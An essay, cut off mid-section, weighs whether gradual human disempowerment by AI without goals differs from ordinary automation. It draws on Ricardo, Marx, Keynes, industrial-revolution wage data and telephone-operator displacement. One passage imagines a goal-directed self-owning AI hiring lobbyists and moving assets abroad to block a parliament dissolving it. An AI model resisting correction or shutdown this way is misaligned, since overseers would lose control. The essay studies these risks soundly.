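# Whether gradual human disempowerment by AI differs from ordinary technological change if AI has no goals

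## What gradual disempowerment claims, and what is left when AI has no goals

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence takes over their roles in each. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud circulated the argument in January 2025 and published it later that year as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Discussions of AI safety usually focus on an abrupt takeover, in which a very capable system pursues an aim its makers did not intend and seizes control to achieve it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any such seizure, as employers, ministries and audiences turn to AI one role at a time because it is cheaper or better, until people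 have little influence left over the institutions that decide how they live.

The argument describes AI both as a supply of labour and thought that institutions can use in place of people, and as a set of new participants in society whose interests compete with ours. The agentless version of the claim keeps only the first description, so people, firms and states have goals but AI systems are not assumed to have any. This version is less exotic, but it is more open to the objection that it describes ordinary technological change. Since industrialisation, machines have repeatedly displaced some kinds of work, people have moved to others, and institutions have adapted while still needing people. This has often been cruel to the people displaced, but humanity has kept its influence over its own affairs.

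### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which run in outline as follows.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems shape our future, and at present they serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
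3. As AI supplies the labour and the thought, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may make it more effective at producing them.
5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one can worsen the rest. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy makes money.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential.

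In AI research, "alignment" usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, so they can call an economy misaligned even when all the software in it follows its instructions.

Explicit alignment is people's deliberate steering of institutions through votes, purchases and law. Implicit alignment is the degree to which institutions serve people because the institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. Kulveit told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that states "need us because we pay taxes and we fight for the states", though how far history supports this is an empirical question. No large society has ever had to do entirely without implicit alignment, so its importance is hard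 to judge from experience, which weakens the argument that losing it would be dangerous.

Buying a cup of coffee, an everyday example from "Gradual Disempowerment", shows how the two kinds of alignment are connected. The buyer explicitly steers the economy, very slightly, towards coffee. But the buyer's money came from a wage, which an employer paid because it needed the work. Most of the price then goes to a barista, a roaster, a shipping crew and a picker, who spend their shares on what they want. None of these people has to care about the others. If machines take over the picking, shipping, roasting and serving, the coffee gets cheaper and may get better, and the chain runs as smoothly as before for anyone who still has money to spend. But the picker and the barista lose their say in what the economy produces, and so does the buyer if machines take over the buyer's own trade. Much of the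 power of consumer choice therefore comes from the economy's need for human labour.

How bad disempowerment is depends on what people have left. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off but lose their share of influence. A state dividend might pay for all the coffee they could drink, but decisions about what to build, fund or fight over would no longer depend on them. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud illustrated the relative kind with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly took no part in a giant new source of wealth. The example makes it easier to believe that a group can hold every formal advantage and still lose its position without a coup. It is weaker support for the claim that humanity could lose its position, because the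 new wealth went to other people and humanity as a whole lost nothing.

The claim also requires that the loss be lasting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this precise by separating two quantities. One is the influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability, given that a hazardous process is under way, that people keep meaningful influence or get it back:

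$$Q_{\text{agency}} = 1 - P(\text{permanent loss of agency} \mid \text{hazardous process})$$

A society could hand over a great deal of influence and still be able to take it back. People routinely delegate to doctors, pilots and central banks while keeping ways to change the rules or the personnel. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Automation statistics are, at most, evidence about the loss of influence.

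The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe concerns people's place in institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term "situational disempowerment" for what happens when a chatbot user comes away with a distorted view of reality or acts on values that are not really their own. It treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

### Taking the goals out

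Some of what Kulveit and colleagues write makes sense only if AI systems have purposes of their own. They envisage AI systems that own themselves (which implies interests), compete with people for land and energy (which implies aims), and consume culture as well as producing it (which implies tastes). Other passages don't assume that AI systems have purposes. They write, in a sentence that CBS News quotes, that the process requires no "deliberate scheme or powergrab by AI systems", and they write in their conclusion that the effect needs no "agentic action by AIs".

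Most of the six claims do not depend on AI having goals. The claim that a state looks after its citizens partly because it needs them concerns how states behave, and the claim that it would need them less if software did their work concerns costs and skills. Money and policy influenced each other before computers existed. The claim that AI will worsen what institutions already do badly does not require AI to have bad intentions either. A betting company that profits from compulsive gamblers will profit more with better software for finding them, even if the software has no goals.

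The difficulty with the last claim, that *people* end up powerless, becomes clear when we rewrite the sentences that rely on goals.

In the original argument, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and the people go without. But software with no goals of its own bids on somebody's behalf. In that case, firms and states buy up land and electricity for data centres because computing earns more per hectare than wheat or housing, and people without wages cannot match the price. Absolute disempowerment remains possible for a great many people, since someone with no income can starve whether or not the AI has goals. But the reason to expect it for everyone is gone, because each purchase benefits somebody, whether a shareholder, a pension fund or a treasury. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presses this objection. It accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens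 whose labour has no value, but finds "little argument" that the loss would reach all humans without misaligned AI. If AI has no goals, the natural outcome is power concentration, in which a few people gain the influence that the rest lose.

A defender of the agentless version can answer that influence may pass to nobody. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes such an end state, in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power has moved to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". Competition might produce this, since companies that reinvest everything outgrow companies that pay their owners, and an owner who slows the process down loses to one who does not. But the quoted phrase describes only the outcome. Without AI goals to explain how people would lose power, the defender needs another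 argument for how it would happen.

A self-owning AI system without goals would resemble a foundation with no living beneficiaries. It would be a legal shell whose charter directs software to run a business and reinvest the profits. If the law allowed it, the shell could grow large and serve no one. Suppose a parliament then voted to dissolve it. A self-owning system with goals would have a reason to prevent the vote, and might hire lobbyists, move its assets abroad and try something else if that failed. The shell would resist only as far as its charter provided, or as the people who draw fees from it could organise. Without an opponent that has its own reasons to resist, the simplest explanation of why people's loss of influence should be permanent no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues offer another explanation, that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another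 until people can no longer reverse them. If AI has no goals, the case for permanence depends almost entirely on that mechanism.

The agentless version of the argument, in which AI has no goals of its own, still allows for AI that acts. Technology companies now sell "agents", programs that carry out long series of steps with little supervision. CBS News illustrates the argument with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose rival installs robots to make the hammers and AI agents to run the business side. The head of Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anybody, but most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the company must follow the rival or close. An agent that buys steel for Hammer Co. has the goal of buying it cheaply, in the thin sense that the firm has set it that task. The argument does not depend on whether the software also has aims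 of its own, because either way the workers lose their jobs when price competition from the rival pushes a reluctant employer to automate.

The agentless version leaves out goals to test how much of the argument holds without them. It is not a forecast that AI systems will never acquire goals. If they do, that would add a danger and fill some of the gaps in the argument just described.

### A neighbouring claim about accumulated harm

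Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives another account of slow catastrophe that is often discussed alongside this one. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI build up and interact, weakening society's resilience until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with domestic crises and broken infrastructure to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

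Like gradual disempowerment, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not require AI systems to have goals, which is one reason people conflate the two. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, as weakened resilience followed by a critical event, but illustrates it with a scenario from Kulveit and colleagues in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. His historical precedent is the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out almost $1 trillion in value and prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash is quite a good example of accumulated fragility but a poor one of disempowerment, since, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost any autonomy.

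In Kasirzadeh's scenario people suffer because institutions fail, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions may work well while mattering less and less to the people who live under them. Both accounts include unemployment, but for Kasirzadeh it is a source of instability, and for Kulveit and colleagues it removes the reason institutions had to pay attention to people. Without the cyberattack, the society in her 2040 scenario might continue in a weakened state or even recover. The loss of participation needs no such trigger and would continue through decades of calm, though a long blackout might slow it by making human labour necessary again. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share warnings as disruptions approach critical thresholds, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Such a network could keep every grid and market running without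 helping citizens whose government had stopped needing them.

If AI has no goals, the claim is that institutions stop depending on human participation, and that people cannot then recover the influence this dependence gave them. A sceptic will say that this amounts to familiar worries about automation, inequality and bureaucracy, none of them catastrophic (the reduction claim). Handloom weavers lost their trade to machines, and citizens have long dealt with offices that were accountable to no one they could name. The question is whether what remains of gradual disempowerment differs from such episodes in kind or only in degree, and whether either kind of difference could turn a bad transition into a catastrophe.

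## The argument that nothing new remains

In full, the reduction claim is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. If AI systems have no goals, every step of gradual disempowerment consists of people, firms and states following their own incentives.
2. All of these steps are already familiar as automation, inequality or bureaucratic alienation, meaning people's estrangement from offices that handle them by rule.
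3. Automation, inequality and bureaucracy have done serious harm, but societies have recovered from it.
4. The agentless version therefore describes a serious problem from which societies can recover, and not a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since only people have incentives in the agentless version. The idea is also old. Karl Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, wrote that wage labour estranges workers from what they make, from the work itself, from their human nature and from one another, so that their own product confronts them as an alien power. He asked whose power this was, ruled out the gods and nature, and concluded that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". Premise 1 applies the same reasoning to software. It does not require anyone to intend the result. The head of Hammer Co., for example, followed an incentive when he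 automated, although he would have preferred not to.

Premise 2 fits the economy and the state well. Replacing workers is automation, and owners using their profits to buy policy is a familiar result of inequality. Software that decides benefit claims continues the kind of administration that worried Max Weber and Hannah Arendt when clerks made the decisions. In an online reply to critics, Duvenaud, a co-author of the original paper, wrote that it mostly argues that "a sustained period of technological unemployment" would make civilisation serve people worse and worse, in a way that would be hard to resist. Technological unemployment is an old worry, but Duvenaud departs from premise 3 by claiming that it would be sustained and that the resulting decline would be hard to resist.

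Culture fits the premise less neatly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier technologies such as the printing press still needed people to pass ideas on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could keep such an ideology going without followers. But if the AI has no goals, somebody has to want the ideology spread, or at least profit from the attention it attracts. Both are already familiar from propaganda and sensational media, so a sceptic can add them to the list in premise 2 without weakening the argument much.

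### Whether familiar causes have familiar results

That leaves premise 3 and the step from it to the conclusion. The step assumes that if we know all the mechanisms, we also know roughly how things will turn out. Fishing is a case where this fails. In a simple textbook model, a stock of $N$ tonnes of fish regrows while a fleet removes a fixed catch $H$ every year:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - H$$

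Here $K$ is the largest stock the water can feed and $r$ is the growth rate of a small stock. Regrowth is fastest when the stock is at half of $K$, where it equals $rK/4$. Suppose $K$ is 100,000 tonnes and $r$ is 0.4 a year, so regrowth can never exceed 10,000 tonnes a year. If the fleet lands 9,900 tonnes a year, a healthy stock settles at 55,000 tonnes and the fishing can continue forever. If the catch then rises 2% to 10,100 tonnes a year, a stock of any size will regrow too slowly to replace it, and the fish eventually run out. The stock shrinks by only about 200 tonnes in the first year and takes more than a century to disappear.

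The boats and the fishermen's incentives are the same in both cases. Someone who had watched the fishery recover from bad years through decades of 9,900-tonne catches would have had good evidence that it always recovers, but that evidence would have been worthless once the catch rose. So premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion false. To be valid, the sceptic's argument needs a further premise, that whatever made recovery possible before will still be there when AI does the displacing.

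The example does not show that AI would push anything past such a threshold. Many quantities can double without anything remarkable happening, and a defender of the agentless version has to say which quantity matters and where the threshold lies. But the example does mean that, when we look at the historical record, how earlier societies recovered matters more than the fact that they did.

### What earlier writers feared, and what followed

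The economist David Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited everyone. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong about workers. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and equipment and spends £13,000 on wages. His men produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine.

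| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, equipment and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, and if the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 buys more. But the wage fund has fallen by more than half, and the men it used to pay are, in Ricardo's word, "redundant". Ricardo reached this result by assuming only ordinary profit-seeking. He also considered replacing workers with horses, which have to eat. If a farmer with a hundred men could get a larger harvest by feeding horses the food that fifty of the men ate, he would replace those fifty.

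Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery, though. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but in practice, he wrote, "these discoveries are gradual". Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and their savings would employ people again. Farmhands replaced by horses might find work in manufacturing or as servants, and people would still be needed to build and operate the machines. J. R. McCulloch, an economist who debated the matter with him, was even more confident. As *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) reconstructs his 1821 argument, machinery lowers prices, lower prices raise demand, and producers rehire the displaced workers to meet it.

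Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, attacked a related claim, that machinery frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. Suppose a carpet manufacturer with 100 workers at £30 a year dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine, leaving none of the savings to rehire anyone. If the machine costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of the 50. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that prices and sales stay constant, so it does not answer McCulloch's argument that cheaper carpets would find more buyers.

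Marx's account of the hand-loom weavers is harder to answer. He put the number of English weavers displaced by the power loom at 800,000. Their trade died out over decades, during which some of them starved and others supported families on 2½d a day. Economists had consoled such workers by saying that the suffering was temporary and that machines took over an industry only gradually. Marx replied that a gradual takeover makes the misery chronic, and that machinery's "temporary effect is really permanent" because it keeps moving into new trades.

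Marx was right about the weavers, and premise 3 is plausible only if "recovered" refers to societies and not to the people whose trade disappeared. He was wrong about wage earners as a whole, at least in the countries that industrialised first. According to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues, the share of American national income paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification, the car and the computer. Machinery kept entering new fields, as he expected, but people kept finding work in others.

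Marx also noticed that machines could weaken workers who still had jobs. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting tools and cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and that his profits rose. Marx considered such machinery the most powerful weapon against strikes, because it let an employer do without the men who were causing him trouble. But Nasmyth still needed 750 men and the boys who minded the machines.

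John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its modern name in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined "technological unemployment" as unemployment caused by finding ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". By his estimate, living standards in Europe and the United States had already risen about fourfold in the modern age. He expected them to rise between four and eight times again within a century, with a working week of perhaps fifteen hours. But he dreaded the leisure, because people had evolved to struggle for subsistence and he thought that without the struggle they might suffer a collective "nervous breakdown".

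The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since. This is usually discussed in terms of inequality or consumer appetites, but it also means that nobody has tested the assumption in Keynes's essay that is most relevant to gradual disempowerment. He assumed that people whose labour was hardly needed would still receive a comfortable share of what machines produced. Most adults have instead kept getting their share by working for wages.

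By the 1970s the worry had extended from jobs to the direction of society. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) traced the idea of technology out of control through political thought. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, explains his term "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the technical means they have. For example, a city might widen its roads because it has cars, then judge its neighbourhoods by how well traffic moves through them. The Society Pages describes another of his terms, "technological drift", in which people commit themselves to large technical systems little by little, for sensible reasons, and find out too late how hard it is to leave.

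Drift of this kind is very close to the agentless version of gradual disempowerment, and Winner described it nearly half a century earlier. The publisher's summary of Winner's book, from Penguin Random House, raises the possibility of "a permanent bondage to our own inventions". The outcome is harder to judge than in the other cases because no statistic measures such bondage. Societies have escaped some commitments of this sort. For example, governments phased out leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, though in both cases industry had a substitute to sell. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Winner in describing technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and carries society along, and objects that this view does not hold across much of human history.

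These precedents strongly support premise 2. They support premise 3 with a large reservation, because every recovery took place in a society where employers and governments still needed most people. The precedents provide little evidence about a society where employers and governments do not.

### A disagreement among people who take the claim seriously

People who work on gradual disempowerment disagree about how much that reservation matters. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose influence even if engineers knew how to build powerful AI systems that switch off when asked. GideonF, a research trainee whose mentors included four of the original paper's co-authors, published the post in July 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.

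A commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that nobody had defined the control people were supposed to be losing. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre, he argued, they could not reliably force it to, because the law protects the company and the procedures take time. Companies already ignore laws, and a few people already hold much of the power. He therefore thought critics of gradual disempowerment would have a reasonable point in saying that "this isn't a new thing". He also thought AI was not obviously speeding it up, except by concentrating wealth and power.

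David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, replied that he thought AI had already played a part in the last couple of years, and that the history was longer if one counted earlier technologies for processing information and modelling people that "help turn money into influence". He placed himself "more in the 'continuation' camp", in contrast to Duvenaud, who would stress that things change once people are redundant. Davidmanheim answered that such a trend went back a couple of decades at most, unless one meant technology in general. Krueger roughly agreed, but suggested algorithmic trading and marketing as older examples.

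The data-centre example shows only that popular control is slow and uneven, because a majority that cannot shut down a company this month can still elect a government that changes the law. Losing the ability to change the law at all would be a further loss. But Davidmanheim is right that the size of any loss depends on how much control people had to begin with, and an account that assumes majorities now get what they want will exaggerate it.

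Krueger's position is a bigger problem for the reduction claim than for Duvenaud. He co-wrote a paper that warns of existential catastrophe, yet he thinks the process it describes largely continues historical trends. These views are consistent, since the fishery's catch also rose by a small and continuous step. Whether gradual disempowerment is new or continuous with the past therefore does not settle whether it is catastrophic or recoverable.

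### Four marks of ordinary technological change

History can reassure us about AI only if the conditions that allowed earlier societies to recover hold again. The four that matter most are time to adapt, other work to go to, institutions that still need people, and the ability to correct mistakes. The first three are already in Ricardo's reassurances. A change that meets all four conditions is ordinary technological change, however unpleasant. The change AI brings could fail to meet any one of them while meeting the others.

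Whether a technology leaves enough time to adapt depends on how quickly people and institutions can change, so an invention that spreads slowly by an engineer's standards can still be fast for a parliament. Decades of warning did little for the hand-loom weavers, but they gave the weavers' children time to enter other trades and Parliament time to limit working hours in the mills. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly enough for similar adjustments. If it spreads faster, many people could be ruined at once, but speed alone would not stop a society from recovering later.

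Whether displaced workers can find other work depends, in the terms of Keynes's definition, on whether new uses for labour are found as fast as ways of saving it. Past machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or doing arithmetic, and people remained better than machines at much of the other work. That would change if machines could also do new work as soon as anyone thought of it, and more cheaply than people. Workers who lost their old jobs would then find machines already doing the new ones.

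Ricardo thought it obvious that institutions would still need people, since someone had to build the machines and work them. Kulveit and colleagues treat this need as a limit on how badly things could go. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, they write, but because they still relied on people, people kept some influence, and systems that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This is too comforting as a summary of history, because slave owners needed their slaves. Being needed has often kept people alive without making them free, but it has also given them something to withhold, which they would lose if nobody needed them.

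A society that can correct its mistakes can notice that a change is going badly and slow it, reshape it or undo it. Marx's history of the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once, shows both the power and the limits of this ability. The weavers of Leyden rioted until the town council banned the loom. Cologne banned it in 1676, an imperial edict forbade it throughout Germany in 1685, and the senate of Hamburg had one burnt in public. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Authorities thus held back a profitable machine for generations, though they eventually gave way. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. But Ricardo argued that resistance is difficult, because if one country refuses machinery, its capital will go abroad and employ nobody at home.

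Disempowerment would be permanent, and so catastrophic in the sense that matters here, only if people lost this last ability. If displacement were sudden, new jobs never came and the state had no use for most of its citizens, a society would be in serious trouble, but it could recover if its citizens could still vote themselves an income and have the vote obeyed. But the four conditions are connected. People have often corrected their rulers' mistakes by striking, refusing to pay taxes or declining to fight, and each of these works only while somebody needs their labour, money or service.

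## Whether AI displaces people faster than institutions can adapt

Ricardo believed that inventions arrive gradually, and he found this reassuring. Many people who worry about AI doubt that this reassurance still applies, and their argument has four premises.

1. AI displaces workers at a rate that depends on how fast the software improves and how quickly employers put it to use.
2. Retraining, law and welfare change at a different rate, which depends on the length of courses, the timing of elections and the habits of officials.
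3. The further displacement runs ahead of adaptation, the more harm people suffer.
4. Displacement will run further ahead with AI than it did with earlier technologies.

If all four are true, AI will do more harm during the transition than earlier technologies did, whether or not it has goals. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about lasting loss, so to support it we also need to know how much of the harm remains once displacement slows down.

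### A model of displacement and re-employment

A small model helps here. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each year a share $d$ of the people who have jobs lose them to machines, and a share $r$ of the people without jobs find new ones. If $u$ is the idle share of the workforce, it stops changing when as many people find work as lose it:

$$d(1-u) = ru \quad\text{so}\quad u = \frac{d}{d+r}$$

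| Displaced each year ($d$) | Re-employed each year ($r$) | Idle share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | about 4% |
| 10% | 50% | about 17% |
| 10% | 20% | about 33% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose half of idle workers find work each year. If displacement rises from 2% of workers a year to 10%, the idle share rises from 4% to 17%, which would be a severe depression. But if displacement returns to 2% after a decade, the idle share falls back to about 5% within three years.

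Only the last row of the table ends with everybody out of work, although it has the slowest displacement. With no re-employment, half the workforce is out of work after about 34 years if 2% of jobs go each year, and in under seven years if 10% do. At either rate, everyone is eventually out of work. The fishery in the previous section collapsed because a slightly larger catch crossed a threshold. This model has no such threshold for $d$, so faster displacement is a difference of degree. Everyone would end up out of work if $r$ fell to zero, which could happen if machines took the new jobs as well as the old ones.

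The model's weakest assumption is that the re-employment rate $r$ stays the same when the displacement rate $d$ rises. Colleges have limited places, employers have limited vacancies, and people without wages buy less from everyone else. Fast displacement is most worrying when it lowers $r$, because the idle share can then grow without any further increase in displacement. If too many people are looking at once and re-employment drops from 50% to 20% a year, the idle share doubles from 17% to 33%.

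Fast change can also lower $r$ before anyone loses a job. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks software will do most translation by the time she graduates has little reason to study translation, and an agency has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of translators gives the agency another reason to buy the software.

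She also has to decide what to study instead. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, writes in Mint (2026) that he long took comfort in the idea that judgment and imagination would remain human work. He gave it up after his chatbot wrote a detailed policy memo on a shortage of care workers, added a political strategy he had not asked for, and turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. One professor's experience tells us little about the labour market. But every retraining scheme depends on guessing which skills will keep their value, and the faster the software improves, the sooner those guesses go out of date.

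Slow legislation can also speed up displacement. An employer who hires a person has to pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that software carries few equivalent costs. Until legislators change this, the law makes software cheaper relative to workers, which encourages employers to replace them, and it fails to protect the people displaced.

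### Sixty years in which wages lagged

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known case of workers waiting for the benefits of machinery. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with the average wage adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book, just as the period was ending. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while profits' share rose from 20% to over 40%. By 1900 labour's share had returned to its late eighteenth-century level.

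Allen argues that the pause in wage growth and the recovery had the same cause. The new machines made capital scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved out of their profits and invested in more mills, railways and equipment. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the stock of capital caught up with what the new technology required, and after that wages rose along with productivity. Nobody had to plan the recovery, but it depended on extra capital making workers more valuable, which may not happen if the new capital can do the work by itself.

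Other economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark, whose work Allen discusses and rejects, thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly, so that workers gained most from industrialisation. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker outgrew what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because workers did not consume what they produced. A spinner's wage could keep up with the value of his yarn and still buy no more bread if bread had become more expensive relative to yarn. In that case, much of the pause was caused by food prices, which rose because of war, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain. Allen considers these causes but treats them as incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

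Whoever is right, the pause is weak evidence that fast technologies are the harmful ones, because technological change during it was slow. On Allen's figures, Britain's efficiency in using labour, land and capital rose by only 0.69% a year between 1800 and 1830, when real wages did not rise at all. Crafts also describes the growth in efficiency as modest. A worker who started at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 by the time wages began to keep pace. So slow change can also do great harm if relief comes even more slowly. This supports the third premise of the speed argument and makes it harder to measure danger by speed alone.

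### How long technologies take to spread

Countries have typically taken decades to adopt new technologies, but the delay has shortened. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average delay was 41 years overall, but 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 for those invented after 2000.

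These averages measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how intensively people use it afterward. They also include many poor countries that waited a long time for the telephone or the tractor. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich ones. AI chatbots reached anyone with an internet connection almost as soon as companies released them, but displacement depends on how intensively people use them, which can still grow slowly.

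Within a country, the share of potential users who have taken up a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, as the economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 for hybrid corn in the American Midwest:

$$Y(t) = \frac{S}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

$S$ is the level at which the technology settles, $t_0$ is the year in which it reaches half that level, and $k$ measures how fast it spreads. Growth is slow at first, peaks at $Sk/4$ a year at the halfway point, and slows again near the end.

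The curve shows how the speed of adoption affects $d$. Suppose a technology will eventually displace 40% of workers from their present jobs. If it takes 40 years to go from 10% to 90% of that displacement, it displaces about 1.1% of the workforce in its worst year. If it takes ten years, it displaces about 4.4%. If half of those out of work find jobs each year, the slow version leaves at most about 2% of the workforce out of work because of the technology, and the fast version about 8%. Both versions affect the same number of jobs, but in the slow version many of the workers would have retired before the technology reached their jobs, and their children would have trained for something else.

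### The telephone operators

The automation of telephone operating in the United States was one of the most abrupt on record. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches that callers controlled by dialing. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it usually converted all subscribers at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used census records to track what happened to the women, comparing cities that had converted with cities that had not.

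The number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The lost jobs made up about 2% of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group the company recruited from. Because turnover was high, the change may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the generations most affected. But later generations of young women were just as likely to work as before. They became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid work in restaurants, and average wages in the affected cities did not noticeably fall.

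The women who already had the job did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them between censuses ten years apart. Operators who were over 25 at the first census were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job at the second if their city had switched to dial telephones in between. Of those still working, roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. Older operators were the most likely to have made a career of the job, and they had the fewest working years left to start a new one.

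Feigenbaum and Gross also report a 1933 government survey that gives a rough real-world value for $r$. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. That is a one-year re-employment rate of 65%, although many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The sample is tiny, and the telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women, which is easier to arrange for a few dozen operators than for a whole clerical workforce.

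Each city changed over suddenly, but the change spread slowly across the country. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. A displaced operator was therefore looking for work in a town where almost every other kind of employer still hired as before. Feigenbaum and Gross find that new jobs made up for less of the loss where this was less true, as in cities dominated by manufacturing or during the slump of the 1930s. This is a concern for AI, because software that can do a telephonist's work today can probably do some of a typist's as well.

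Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate connecting telephone calls, a task that is easy to describe. The company's production system had grown up around its operators, and nearly everything else it did depended on how they worked. AT&T therefore had to adapt both the machines and the rest of its business to fit each other. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

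### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to meet obstacles like these. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), and again a few months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society. They divide the chain into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan applies these stages to programming in a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the capability, and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and society has adapted once highly personalised software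 is normal.

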